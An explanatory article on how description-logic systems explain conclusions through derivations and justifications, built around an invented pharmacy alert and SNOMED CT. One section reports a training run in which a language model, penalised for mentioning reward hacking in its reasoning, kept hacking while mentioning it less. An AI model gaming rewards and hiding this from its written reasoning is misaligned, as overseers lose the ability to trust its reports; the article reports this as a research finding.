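# How logic-based AI systems can explain their conclusions to users, and where the explanation breaks down

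## How a logic-based system stores knowledge and draws conclusions

A logic-based AI system stores knowledge as explicit statements in a formal language and deduces conclusions from them. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) traces concern about explaining such systems to the late 1970s and early 1980s, when engineers built "expert systems" to emulate specialists in medicine, engineering and geology. Their successors now mostly maintain large technical vocabularies, especially in medicine.

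Every conclusion a logic-based system draws follows from statements that somebody wrote down, so the system can show a user which statements a conclusion rests on and how it follows from them. Some researchers consider this record an explanation, while others hold that it leaves out much of what the user wanted to know. Judging between these views requires some knowledge of what the systems contain and what their conclusions guarantee.

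### The parts of a knowledge base

The set of statements is called the knowledge base, and each statement is an axiom. Some axioms are general, such as "every amoxicillin is a penicillin", and others are facts about individuals, such as "this prescription contains that drug". Specialists call the general axioms the TBox and the facts the ABox. A knowledge base that mainly defines and relates the terms of a field, such as medicine, is usually called an ontology.

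Ławrynowicz (2023) explains in *A Knowledge Engineering Primer* that a knowledge base differs from a database with some rules attached because it comes with a reasoner, a program that derives new facts from the ones already there.

Most of the work on explanation uses description logics (DLs), a family of logics for stating how classes (called "concepts" in the technical literature) and relations (called "roles") are connected. Six pieces of notation are enough to read nearly everything that follows.

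| Notation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| C ⊑ D | every C is a D | Amoxicillin ⊑ Penicillin |
| C ⊓ D | whatever is both C and D | Prescription ⊓ Contraindicated |
| ∃r.C | whatever has relation r to at least one C | ∃contains.Penicillin: anything with some penicillin in it |
| ∀r.C | whatever has relation r only to Cs | ∀contains.Penicillin: anything with no ingredients except penicillins |
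| ¬C | whatever is not a C | ¬PenicillinAllergic |
| ⊥ | the empty class | Ibuprofen ⊓ Penicillin ⊑ ⊥: nothing is both |

In the fourth row, ∀contains.Penicillin includes even an empty box, because the box has no ingredient that could break the condition. Facts have a simpler notation, in which C(a) means that the individual a is a C, and r(a,b) means that a has relation r to b.

### A prescription for Anna

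Suppose a pharmacy system holds these nine axioms:

1. Amoxicillin ⊑ Penicillin. Every amoxicillin is a penicillin.
2. HasRecordedReaction ⊑ PenicillinAllergic. Anyone with a recorded reaction to penicillin is allergic to it.
3. Prescription ⊓ ∃contains.Penicillin ⊓ ∃prescribedTo.PenicillinAllergic ⊑ Contraindicated. A prescription that contains a penicillin and is for someone allergic to penicillin is contraindicated, meaning that the patient should not have it.
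4. Prescription(p1). The item p1 is a prescription.
5. contains(p1,d1). It contains the drug d1.
6. Amoxicillin(d1). That drug is amoxicillin.
7. prescribedTo(p1,anna). The prescription is for Anna.
8. HasRecordedReaction(anna). Anna has a recorded reaction to penicillin.
9. Ibuprofen ⊑ AntiInflammatory. Ibuprofen is an anti-inflammatory drug.

From these it follows that p1 is contraindicated: Contraindicated(p1).

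The pharmacy is invented, but hospitals use similar alerts. Axiom 1 states a fact of pharmacology. Axiom 2 is cruder because it treats an entry in a record as a diagnosis. In the qualitative study *Rationalizing antibiotic prescribing for bacterial pneumonia in patients with reported penicillin allergy*, doctors valued penicillin alerts as a safety net but complained that the pop-up did not show what the reaction had been. One pointed out that the entry might not reflect a true allergy. Another estimated that more than half of junior doctors never look up the reaction because doing so takes extra steps.

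### What it means for a conclusion to follow

Logicians define "follows from" by way of possible situations. An interpretation is one such situation, with a stock of individuals and a settled answer to which of them belong to which class and which relations hold between them. If every axiom of the knowledge base is true in it, the interpretation is a model of the knowledge base. A knowledge base entails a statement when the statement is true in all of its models. Ławrynowicz puts this as a relation between sets: writing M(KB) for the models of the knowledge base and M(α) for the situations in which a statement α is true,

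KB ⊨ α if and only if M(KB) ⊆ M(α).

In any situation where the nine axioms hold, the drug d1 is an amoxicillin, so by axiom 1 it is a penicillin, and p1, which contains it, belongs to ∃contains.Penicillin. Anna has a recorded reaction, so by axiom 2 she is allergic, and p1, which is prescribed to her, belongs to ∃prescribedTo.PenicillinAllergic. Since p1 is also a prescription, by axiom 3 it is contraindicated. This argument does not use axiom 9 and assumes nothing about the situation beyond the other axioms. It therefore works for every model, so the knowledge base entails Contraindicated(p1).

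A reasoner cannot check the models one by one, because there are infinitely many. One common design instead applies a small set of inference rules to the axioms. For example, the reasoner ELK, which Kazakov, Krötzsch and Simančík describe in *The Incredible ELK*, adds C ⊑ E when it has derived C ⊑ D and the ontology contains D ⊑ E. The procedure is sound because each rule produces only logical consequences of its inputs. A procedure that also finds every consequence of the relevant kind is complete. Reasoners use such procedures to check whether an individual belongs to a class, work out the full hierarchy of classes (classification), and test whether the axioms contradict one another. To explain a conclusion, software can then identify the axioms that the conclusion depends on, called a justification, or set out the intermediate steps as a proof.

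Soundness guarantees that a reasoner never draws a false conclusion from true axioms. Koopmann points out in *Explaining Reasoning Results for Description Logic Ontologies* that if the system reaches a false conclusion and the reasoner has no bugs, the error must be in the knowledge base, where someone can find and fix it. Soundness does not guarantee that the axioms themselves are true. If Anna's "reaction" was an upset stomach that a nurse typed into the wrong field, the reasoner still derives Contraindicated(p1), and the derivation is still valid.

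In these logics, adding axioms never removes a conclusion, because a new axiom can only rule models out, and a statement that was true in all the old models is still true in those that remain. This property is called monotonicity, and it can surprise people. Suppose an allergist tests Anna and finds that she tolerates amoxicillin, and the pharmacy adds this as a tenth axiom. Contraindicated(p1) still follows until someone deletes or rewrites an axiom, presumably axiom 2. If the tenth axiom contradicts the others, no model is left, so every statement is trivially true in all models and the knowledge base entails everything.

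### What the system does not know

Ben, another customer, has no recorded reaction to anything. Is he allergic to penicillin?

If Ben's records don't mention a penicillin allergy, an ordinary database returns "no" when queried about one, because it treats anything absent from the records as false (the closed-world assumption). Description logics treat unstated facts as unknown (the open-world assumption). Ben is allergic in some models of the pharmacy's knowledge base but not in others, so neither PenicillinAllergic(ben) nor its negation follows.

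Ławrynowicz illustrates the difference between the closed-world and open-world assumptions with a table of foods and their allergens. The table lists soya for dark soy sauce, milk for cream and nuts for peanuts, but doesn't list gluten for any of them. A closed-world query for gluten-free products therefore returns all three. But cream and soy sauce may well contain gluten that nobody has entered yet, which matters to a customer with coeliac disease. Under the open-world assumption, the system lists peanuts as gluten-free only after someone adds an axiom that they contain no gluten.

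*Towards A More Reasonable Semantic Web* (2024) quotes the paper that introduced the two terms, which observed that a closed-world system accepts some answers because it has failed to find a proof of the opposite. Such answers are provisional, so if someone records a reaction for Ben tomorrow, the system will withdraw yesterday's "not allergic". Closed-world reasoning is therefore not monotonic, but it gives definite answers, which are correct where the records are complete. A pharmacy probably has a complete list of its stock but an incomplete list of its customers' allergies. The survey *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023) covers intermediate schemes for such cases, which close some parts of a knowledge base and leave others open.

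The open-world assumption is the more cautious default for medicine. *NeurOWL* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that real ontologies are often incomplete, because knowledge in a field keeps changing and expert curation is expensive. The drawback is that the system gives no answer where people expect one. Axiom 5 gives p1 one ingredient, a penicillin, and most readers would conclude that p1 contains only penicillin. The reasoner cannot derive that conclusion, ∀contains.Penicillin(p1), because p1 might have another ingredient that the axioms leave out.

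The web ontology language OWL, the main standard built on description logics, does not assume that different names stand for different things. In another of Ławrynowicz's examples, the knowledge base lists both Jan and Marcin as Ola's father, and an axiom allows each person only one father. The reasoner concludes that Jan and Marcin are the same man, although one would expect an error message.

### EL, ALC and the price of expressiveness

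Description logics differ in which symbols they allow, and this choice greatly affects computing time. EL, the standard lightweight logic, allows ⊓, ∃r.C and a class that contains everything. ALC adds ¬, ∀r.C, ⊥ and "or". All nine pharmacy axioms can be written in EL.

In EL, a reasoner can decide whether one class falls under another in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the knowledge base. Baader, Brandt and Lutz (2005) showed in *Pushing the EL Envelope* that this remains true after several additions to the logic. Their procedure keeps a list of the classes that contain each class and applies fixed rules to extend these lists until no rule produces a new entry. The number of possible entries is polynomial in the size of the knowledge base, so the procedure finishes in polynomial time.

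Adding negation, though, makes EL equivalent to ALC, for which the same problem is ExpTime-complete. No algorithm can solve it in polynomial time on every input, and in the worst case the number of steps grows exponentially. Adding only "or" makes the problem equally hard. Roughly speaking, "or" forces the reasoner to consider separate cases, and fifty independent either-or choices allow more than a thousand trillion combinations.

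One addition that requires little extra computation is ⊥, which lets an engineer declare that two classes have no members in common. The pharmacy could introduce a class PenicillinTolerant, add PenicillinAllergic ⊓ PenicillinTolerant ⊑ ⊥, and then record that Ben is not allergic by putting him in PenicillinTolerant, without the heavier computation that full negation requires.

These are worst-case results, and they predict actual running times only loosely. The medical terminology SNOMED CT has about 300,000 classes. Kazakov and colleagues calculate that testing every pair of them, at a millisecond per test, would take 25,000 hours, or nearly three years, even though that procedure is polynomial. ELK classifies the whole terminology in about five seconds, partly because it derives only the relationships that hold, about five million, or less than 0.01% of the possible pairs. Koopmann reports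 that highly optimised reasoners also cope with large real ontologies in logics whose worst case is far beyond that of ALC. This speed does not help a user see why a conclusion holds, and according to Koopmann, the newest of these reasoners use algorithms so complex that non-experts struggle to understand them.

### Where such systems are in use

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, adopted OWL in 2004 and updated it to OWL 2 in 2009. According to Konev, Lutz and colleagues (2017), in *Exact Learning of Lightweight Description Logic Ontologies*, the original standard came from the ALC family, while OWL 2 added restricted versions for faster reasoning, among them OWL 2 EL. SNOMED CT uses OWL 2 EL, and healthcare systems rely on it to exchange clinical information with a common meaning. Its definitions look much like axiom 3. Dilworth, Yang and colleagues (2025),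 in *Hierarchical Retrieval with Out-Of-Vocabulary Queries*, give one: a disorder of the endocrine system is a

Disease ⊓ ∃FindingSite.StructureOfEndocrineSystem,

that is, a disease located in some structure of the endocrine system. Biologists use description logics too. The Gene Ontology, a vocabulary for what genes do, fits within a small extension of EL, and ELK's users have modelled the neuroanatomy of flies.

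### Three kinds of user

Preece and colleagues list six kinds of people who may want explanations from AI systems in general, ranging from a system's creators to its auditors. For the pharmacy, three are enough: the engineer who maintains the knowledge base, the domain expert, and the person affected by the outcome.

The engineer can read the notation and change the axioms. When the system wrongly concludes that p1 is contraindicated, the engineer wants to know which axiom to repair, but may not know whether axiom 2 is medically correct.

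The pharmacist, as domain expert, supplies and checks the medical content and, in this example, also decides whether to hand over the drug. Pharmacists rarely read description logic, so Konev and colleagues modelled an idealised conversation between an engineer and an expert who knows the field perfectly and answers every question truthfully, but cannot write down the ontology. The engineer may ask whether a given inclusion C ⊑ D holds, or whether the draft is complete and, if it is not, for an example of what is missing. Even under these conditions, for EL no strategy guarantees that the engineer will reconstruct the whole ontology with a polynomial number of questions of polynomial size. Real experts are harder to work with, and they do not reliably share the ontology's vocabulary. When Dilworth and colleagues analysed 54,986 real searches of a SNOMED CT browser, only 15.1% matched a term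 in the terminology.

Anna, the person affected, doesn't see the axioms and probably doesn't see the screen, so she gets her explanation from the pharmacist. The hospital case study *Explainable AI, but explainable to whom?* (2021) found the same chain of explanation around an AI system called LungX. Radiologists and intensive-care clinicians needed explanations accurate enough to base a decision on and simple enough to pass on to a patient. Anna will want to know why she can't have the drug her doctor prescribed. She may also be the only one of the three who remembers what the recorded reaction actually was.

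## The case that the derivation is itself the explanation

Logical reasoning has a reputation for being "explainable by design", as Borgwardt notes in *Concise Justifications Versus Detailed Proofs for Description Logic Entailments*. On this view, the derivation of a conclusion already explains it by giving the reasons, and the system only has to present them well.

Koopmann argues that a false conclusion in a logic-based system must come from a false axiom, unless the reasoner has a bug. Engineers write the axioms in a format that people can read and machines can process, so someone can find the false axiom and correct it. Koopmann holds that systems that learn from data cannot match this transparency and control.

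If p1 turns out to be safe for Anna, for example, one of the axioms behind the alert is wrong. The argument doesn't show which one, and Koopmann accepts that in an ontology with tens of thousands of statements, nobody could find it without software.

Borgwardt gives a small example of such a search. An ontology of six axioms about cows has the absurd consequence that all grass is an animal. Four of the axioms are responsible:

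- Every cow is a mammal.
- Every mammal is an animal.
- Whatever eats something is an animal.
- A cow is, by definition, anything that eats only grass.

A careful reader may spot the faulty axiom at once, but the derivation shows how it leads to the wrong conclusion. A thing that eats nothing eats "only grass", just as an empty box contains only penicillins. By the last axiom it is therefore a cow, and so an animal. Things that eat something are also animals, so everything is an animal, including grass. Of the four axioms, only the definition of a cow needs to change.

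### The argument from Cyc

Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, ask for more than Koopmann does. Lenat led Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand in a formal language, which produced tens of millions of statements over four decades and about 2,000 person-years. The paper lists sixteen abilities that a trustworthy AI needs. The first is explanation, which means the system should "be able to recount its line of reasoning" behind any answer. A user who keeps asking "Why is that?" should get more and more basic knowledge, each piece with its source, until only given truths are left. Lenat and Marcus admit that people rarely hold one another to this standard but do expect it in science and in important decisions, such as those about a family member's healthcare.

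In Lenat and Marcus's worked example, a program has to determine whether a parent who sees a daughter take her first step is smiling. It has a handful of rules, including that people love their children, that a first step is a significant accomplishment, that the accomplishments of people you love make you happy, and that happy people smile. The program assumes that the parent is not smiling and combines statements until it reaches a contradiction, which shows that the parent is smiling. Lenat and Marcus consider the whole chain of steps to be the answer to "Why?"

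Koopmann's argument does not fully apply to this example, because nearly all of Cyc's rules are true only by default. The knowledge base can be free of mistakes even if the parent is not smiling, since "People love their children" is a good rule with exceptions. Exceptions also become more likely as arguments get longer. Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long, and if a hundred independent premises each hold 99% of the time, they all hold only about 37% of the time.

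Cyc therefore collects arguments for and against each answer and applies further rules to choose between them. Suppose Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria. Most Spaniards mainly speak Spanish at home, but in the example most residents of Vitoria mainly speak Basque, and Cyc chooses the more specific argument. An explanation of its answer about Fred has to include the rejected argument, which a description-logic derivation never needs to do.

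Lenat and Marcus report that Cyc produces a complete, auditable trace of every argument, including where each fact and rule came from. Lenat led the project, and outsiders have had little chance to test this claim. Cyc is proprietary, and *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that this may be why it had little influence on AI research outside the company.

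### What a derivation offers the pharmacy

The case for derivations is that they are complete and that other people can check them, repeat them, and dispute them one premise at a time. These advantages hold to different degrees.

The derivation of Contraindicated(p1) needs axioms 1 to 8. If the screen left out axiom 7, which records that the prescription is for Anna, the conclusion would no longer follow, because the other seven axioms have a model in which p1 is for somebody with no allergy. Anyone who checked the derivation would find the gap. In this sense a derivation is complete, but checking it reveals only missing premises that the logic requires. The severity of Anna's reaction and the urgency of her infection may matter a great deal to the decision, yet they never enter the derivation because no axiom mentions them.

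Checking a derivation is much easier than finding one. A short program, or a pharmacist who can follow the notation, can check the few steps from the axioms to the alert without relying on the reasoner. Koopmann's proviso about bugs therefore matters much less, because if a conclusion doesn't follow from the axioms, the reasoner cannot supply a derivation that passes an independent check. Checking cannot catch a conclusion the reasoner missed, since there is no derivation to inspect.

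Since the steps are valid, anyone who rejects the alert must reject at least one of the eight axioms, and different people can challenge different ones. The pharmacist can verify axioms 4 to 7 by looking at the label but may doubt axiom 2, which treats every recorded reaction as an allergy. Anna may remember that the "reaction" in axiom 8 was an upset stomach. A note that a nurse made the entry years ago, with no symptoms listed, would help the pharmacist see what to question, but the formula HasRecordedReaction(anna) contains no such note. The derivation also gives no reason for adopting axiom 2, a gap that critics found in the rule traces of MYCIN, a 1970s expert system for treating infections. If Anna successfully disputes axiom 8, the pharmacy no longer has grounds for the alert, but it still doesn't know whether the drug is safe.

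People can also test the intermediate steps against evidence. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, Cyc started from statistical correlations between patients' mutations and their diseases, many of them spurious, and searched for a chain of causes that could explain each one. One chain ran from a mutation through a gene, a protein and a series of reactions to early osteoporosis. According to Lenat and Marcus, such chains usually led to predictions along the way, for instance that the patient would have slightly raised vitamin D levels, which researchers could check in the patient database. In the pharmacy example, an allergist can test the intermediate statement that Anna is allergic to penicillin.

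The derivation is easy to repeat because entailment is a relation between statements and doesn't depend on when it is checked. An auditor who has the axioms as they stood on the day of the alert can derive it again months later, on another machine and with another reasoner, though the proof may be different. In one of Borgwardt's examples, a proof from ELK contains twelve statements, while the tool LETHE needs five to reach the same conclusion from the same two axioms. Cyc offers a weaker guarantee because it interrupts reasoning that exceeds its time limit, so it may not answer a question that it could answer with more time.

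### The written reasoning of language models

Language models can also write out their reasoning before they answer, and the text may look much like a derivation. But nothing guarantees that the answer depends on that text, or that the text includes everything that led to the answer.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally affected the model's written reasoning too. Reward hacking means scoring well in training without doing the task as intended. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the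 model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

This was a small run that didn't lead to a production model, and Google presents it as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The starting figure matters more than the rise for the comparison with derivations, because about one hack in nine already went unmentioned at the beginning of training. The model still disclosed nearly two thirds of its hacks at the end, so a reader can learn a good deal from such text but has no test for omissions. Reasoning that leaves out a shortcut can still read well, whereas the pharmacy's derivation visibly fails if axiom 7 is removed.

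A language model could also write a formal derivation from the nine axioms. If every step passed an independent check, that derivation would be as good as one from a reasoner, although it would not show how the model produced it.

### Explanations rebuilt after the fact

The proofs that logic-based systems display may reveal little about how the program reached its conclusions. Koopmann notes that most reasoners for the more expressive description logics do not work by applying inference rules to the axioms. Many use tableau methods, which test whether a statement follows by trying to build a model in which it is false. If every attempt fails, the knowledge base entails the statement.

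To test Contraindicated(p1), a tableau reasoner adds the assumption ¬Contraindicated(p1) to the pharmacy's axioms. It works out that d1 is a penicillin and that Anna is allergic. By axiom 3, a thing that is not contraindicated must fail at least one of the rule's conditions, so the reasoner tries each possibility:

- p1 is not a prescription. This contradicts axiom 4.
- p1 contains no penicillin. Then d1 is not a penicillin, but the reasoner has already worked out that it is.
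- p1 is not for anyone with a penicillin allergy. Then Anna is not allergic, which again contradicts an earlier result.

The program has ruled out every possibility, so no model of the axioms makes the conclusion false. This establishes that p1 is contraindicated, but the proof is a collection of failed attempts to build a counterexample. A large ontology may produce a great many of these, most of no interest to the user.

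Explanation software therefore constructs a proof after the reasoner has reached its conclusion. It can treat the reasoner as a black box, querying it to find which axioms are enough for the conclusion and which intermediate statements follow from them, and then assemble the answers into a chain. A sceptic could fairly object that people criticise language models for the same thing, composing a tidy account after reaching the answer.

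The objection applies less to ELK, which does use inference rules, but even there the display is selective. ELK returns all the inference steps that can lead to a conclusion, and in Borgwardt's comparison a separate program then picked out a proof of minimal size. Cyc's explanations differ more from its actual reasoning. It has more than 1,100 specialised reasoners, one of which stores the results of long chains in advance. When asked whether Austin is in the Milky Way, Cyc looks up the answer in one step, so an explanation that lists the dozens of places in between describes a search it did not carry out on that occasion. Lenat adds in a footnote that the general theorem prover had timed out on more than a million queries in a row, and that the team switched it off about ten years earlier. Cyc would therefore probably not use the textbook refutation to reach the answer about the smiling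 parent now.

Defenders can reply that a valid derivation is a reason to accept its conclusion, however anyone reached that conclusion. A pharmacist may recognise the problem at a glance and open Anna's record only afterwards, but the record still supports the decision just as well.

People distrust after-the-fact reasons because whoever gives them might have decided the same way without them. An employer who cites a candidate's lack of experience might have turned down an experienced candidate too. A sound and complete reasoner cannot behave like this, because its verdict depends only on whether the axioms entail the statement, whatever procedure it runs. Without axiom 8, Contraindicated(p1) no longer follows, so ELK and a tableau reasoner must both stop reporting it. A user can correctly predict this change from the rebuilt proof, even though the proof does not describe the computation.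 No comparable theorem connects a language model's written reasoning with its answers.

Admittedly, a rebuilt derivation explains why the conclusion holds but not how the program arrived at it. That is enough for the pharmacist and for Anna, but sometimes not for the engineer. An engineer can't learn from a proof why the reasoner took an hour to process a small change to the ontology. The proof may also contain a bad step if the explanation software relies on a faulty reasoner to confirm each one. A separate checker would catch the bad step, but the engineer would still have to look for the fault in the reasoner's code.

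## Justifications: which statements a conclusion rests on

The simplest kind of derivation lists the axioms that a conclusion needs and leaves out the rest. If a knowledge base K entails a statement α, a justification for α is a set J of axioms from K that meets two conditions:

- J ⊨ α, so the axioms in J are enough for the conclusion.
- J′ ⊭ α for every J′ ⊂ J, so no smaller selection from J is enough.

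A justification therefore contains no unnecessary axioms, although another justification for the same conclusion may have fewer. Researchers call the search for justifications "axiom pinpointing". *Explaining Description Logic Reasoning* (Borgwardt, 2026) lists "minimal conflict set" and "why-provenance" among the names other fields use for justifications.

In the pharmacy, axioms 1 to 8 form a justification for Contraindicated(p1). They are enough, because the argument for the alert uses nothing else. To see that none of them can go, it helps to look for a situation in which the other seven hold and p1 is not contraindicated. There is one for each axiom:

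| Axiom removed | A situation that fits the other seven |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amoxicillin is not a penicillin. |
| 2 | Anna has a recorded reaction but no allergy. |
| 3 | Nothing counts as contraindicated. |
| 4 | p1 is only a draft, not a prescription. |
| 5 | p1 contains some other drug instead of d1. |
| 6 | d1 is ibuprofen. |
| 7 | p1 is for someone with no allergy. |
| 8 | Anna has no recorded reaction and no allergy. |

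Smaller sets need no separate check, because removing axioms never adds conclusions. Since the conclusion doesn't follow when any one of the eight is missing, it doesn't follow when several are missing. Axiom 9, about ibuprofen, can be true in every one of these situations, so adding it doesn't make the conclusion follow. The nine axioms therefore contain only this one justification.

### Finding one justification with any reasoner

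Software can find a justification without inventing such situations, using only a reasoner that can determine whether a given set of axioms entails a given statement. The simplest method starts with the whole knowledge base. It removes one axiom at a time, uses the reasoner to check whether the conclusion still follows, and puts the axiom back only if it doesn't. In the pharmacy example, this takes nine calls to the reasoner and removes only axiom 9, leaving axioms 1 to 8 as the justification.

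One pass through the axioms is enough, because an axiom that the software puts back never becomes removable later. The software puts an axiom back when the conclusion doesn't follow from the rest of the current set. Later removals only shrink that set, so the conclusion still won't follow without the axiom.

This method is called "black-box" because it uses only the reasoner's yes-or-no answers. It therefore works with any reasoner, including the tableau programs that produce no readable proof. "Glass-box" methods instead modify the reasoner to record the axioms it uses. Horridge, Parsia and Sattler, in *Computing Explanations for Entailments in Description Logic Based Ontologies*, compared the two on conclusions from more than twenty published ontologies and found that an optimised black-box search was at least as fast. They recommend the black-box approach because modifying a reasoner is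 hard and ties the explanations to that reasoner.

A glass-box record may also include axioms that the conclusion doesn't need (Peñaloza, 2019, *Explaining Axiom Pinpointing*), so programmers often run the remove-and-retest method on it afterwards. In tests on SNOMED CT, this step removed little, reducing the average recorded set from 7.7 axioms to 6.6 (Suntisrivaraporn, 2009, *Polynomial-Time Reasoning Support for Design and Maintenance of Large-Scale Biomedical Ontologies*).

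The simple method makes one call per axiom. In EL each call takes polynomial time, so the whole search does too. In ALC a single call may take exponential time, and repeating it for every axiom makes the problem only a little worse. Even so, as Peñaloza points out, half a million calls at a millisecond each take well over five minutes, and a call on a huge ontology usually takes longer than a millisecond.

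A divide-and-conquer version discards axioms in bulk:

1. Split the axioms into two halves.
2. If one half is enough for the conclusion, discard the other half and go on splitting.
3. If neither half is enough, both contain something the conclusion needs. Shrink the first half while keeping all of the second, and then shrink the second half while keeping what remains of the first.
4. When a part is down to a single axiom, keep it.

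In step 3, every later test includes the axioms that the software is keeping. In the pharmacy example, neither {1, 2, 3, 4} nor {5, 6, 7, 8, 9} is enough by itself, so the software has to work through both. It finds an axiom it can discard only near the end, when it has to choose between axioms 8 and 9. It needs fifteen calls, six more than the simple method.

The halving method saves calls when the justification is much smaller than the knowledge base, because a single call can then eliminate half of the axioms. Baader and Suntisrivaraporn (2008), in *Debugging Snomed ct Using Axiom Pinpointing in the Description Logic EL+*, worked with a release of SNOMED CT that had 379,704 axioms. The simple method makes one call per axiom, whereas they estimate that the halving method finds a justification of nine axioms in about a hundred calls.

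The number of calls stays polynomial even in the worst case. Koopmann's proof uses the fact that the two halves never overlap. A set of n axioms allows at most n − 1 splits before only single axioms are left, and each split requires at most two calls, so the total is at most 2(n − 1).

### Finding all of them

Suppose the pharmacy also imports Anna's hospital record, which states directly that she is allergic to penicillin. This adds axiom H, PenicillinAllergic(anna). The alert now has two justifications, {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8} and {1, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, H}. The software finds one or the other depending on the order in which it tests the axioms. If it tests axiom 2 before H, it discards axiom 2 as unnecessary, and if it tests H first, it discards H.

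Software can find every justification by building a hitting-set tree, a technique that Raymond Reiter developed for diagnosing faults. The software finds one justification by either of the methods above and places it at the root. For each axiom in that justification, it draws a branch, removes the axiom from the knowledge base, and looks for a justification in what is left. Any justification it finds becomes a new node with its own branches, and a branch ends when the conclusion no longer follows.

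The pharmacy's tree has {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8} at the root and eight branches below it. Six end at once, because there is no alert without axiom 1, 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7. The branches for axioms 2 and 8 both lead to a node with the justification that contains H. Each of these two nodes has seven branches, which all end immediately because the knowledge base has no third justification.

This procedure finds every justification. Any justification other than the root must lack at least one of the root's axioms, since otherwise it would contain the whole root plus axioms it does not need. It therefore remains in the branch that removes the missing axiom, and the same argument applies at every node further down. The tree is finite because no path can remove the same axiom twice.

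Every path that ends gives a set of axioms that, when removed together, eliminate the conclusion. Suntisrivaraporn calls such a set a diagnosis if every axiom in it is needed. The alert has eight diagnoses: each of the axioms 1, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 alone, and the pairs {2, H} and {8, H}.

This matters if Anna disputes the alert. Suppose she convinces the pharmacist that her "reaction" was an upset stomach, and the engineer deletes axiom 8. The alert stays because the hospital's entry still supports it. An engineer who had seen only the justification with axiom 8 would not have expected this. Two justifications are also not always independent evidence. The hospital may have copied its entry from the pharmacy, and neither justification would show that.

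### How justifications multiply

A small knowledge base can contain an enormous number of justifications. Koopmann gives a family of examples built from three axioms per stage, for i from 0 to n − 1:

- Cᵢ ⊑ Aᵢ ⊓ Bᵢ
- Aᵢ ⊑ Cᵢ₊₁
- Bᵢ ⊑ Cᵢ₊₁

The conclusion C₀ ⊑ Cₙ follows from a chain of n stages, each with the three axioms Cᵢ ⊑ Aᵢ ⊓ Bᵢ, Aᵢ ⊑ Cᵢ₊₁ and Bᵢ ⊑ Cᵢ₊₁. A justification needs the first axiom and either one of the other two from every stage, so there are 2ⁿ justifications. For n = 10, the knowledge base has only 30 axioms, but the conclusion has 1,024 justifications of 20 axioms each.

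Deleting A₀ ⊑ C₁ leaves 512 of the 1,024 justifications, so the conclusion still follows. To remove the conclusion, an engineer must delete one of the ten forks, or both ways onward at the same stage, so there are only twenty diagnoses. When there are many justifications, knowing which axioms they all share is therefore more useful than reading them one by one.

Most conclusions in real ontologies are much simpler. Baader and Suntisrivaraporn sampled 27,477 conclusions from SNOMED CT and found that 68% had a single justification. The justifications they computed had seven axioms on average and 36 at most. But when Suntisrivaraporn later examined conclusions with more than one justification, he found that about 44% had at least ten. Some searches for all of a conclusion's justifications took up to 72 hours, and the longest list he obtained had 158 justifications.

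Newer methods are much faster. In *Enumerating Justifications using Resolution*, Kazakov and Skočovský start from the inference steps that a reasoner such as ELK supplies, rather than treating the reasoner as a black box. In about 21 hours, they computed every justification for all 5,415,670 class inclusions that follow from the 2015 edition of SNOMED CT. One conclusion had 942,658 justifications, which is too many to read, but their program can produce the shortest ones first. That is probably the best order for a person who will look at only a few.

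Finding justifications can be fast in practice, but it remains hard in theory. Kazakov and Skočovský note that even checking whether a list of justifications is complete is NP-hard, so nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it. A user who sees three justifications can't rule out a fourth until the software has finished its search.

A conclusion with few justifications can still have many diagnoses, which are sets of axioms whose removal eliminates the conclusion. For SNOMED CT conclusions with two to nine justifications, Suntisrivaraporn found about 50 diagnoses on average and 4,539 in one case. A typical diagnosis contained only two or three axioms, so removing an unwanted conclusion takes few deletions, but someone who knows the medicine has to choose which ones.

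### The amputated finger

The January 2005 release of SNOMED CT, which Baader and Suntisrivaraporn studied, entailed that every amputation of a finger is an amputation of a hand. A hospital using it to count hand amputations would have included patients who had lost only a finger.

The cause was how SNOMED CT represents anatomy. EL cannot express the rule that a part of a part is also a part of the whole. SNOMED CT works around this with three classes for each body part, called a structure-entire-part (SEP) triplet. For the hand, one class stands for the entire hand, another for its proper parts, and the "hand structure" class covers both. Finger structures are parts of the hand, and parts of the hand are hand structures, so whatever happens in a finger structure also happens in a hand structure. This gives the right result for injuries, since an injury to a finger is an injury to the hand,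 but it also makes the amputation of a finger an amputation of the hand, which is absurd.

Baader and Suntisrivaraporn first ran the simple remove-and-retest method on the whole ontology, and it had not finished after 24 hours. The halving method took 26 minutes and returned six axioms, which Suntisrivaraporn sets out in full. In words, they are:

- Every amputation of a finger is an "amputation of finger without thumb".
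- An amputation of finger without thumb is, by definition, a hand excision with amputation as its method and a finger structure as its direct site.
- An amputation of a hand is, by definition, a hand excision with amputation as its method and a hand structure as its site.
- A direct site is a site.
- Every finger structure is a digit structure of the hand and a part of the hand.
- Every part of the hand is a hand structure and a part of the upper extremity.

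An engineer can't ask many questions if each answer takes 26 minutes, so Baader and Suntisrivaraporn cut the ontology down before searching it. Their program starts with the name AmputationOfFinger and collects every axiom whose left-hand side uses only names it has already reached. It then adds the names on the right-hand side of those axioms and repeats until it finds nothing new. They proved that the resulting module contains every justification for every class that AmputationOfFinger falls under. The module had 57 axioms and took 0.04 seconds to extract, and the halving method then found the justification in half a second. Across their larger sample of conclusions, the simple method was faster than halving on such small modules, as it was on the nine pharmacy axioms.

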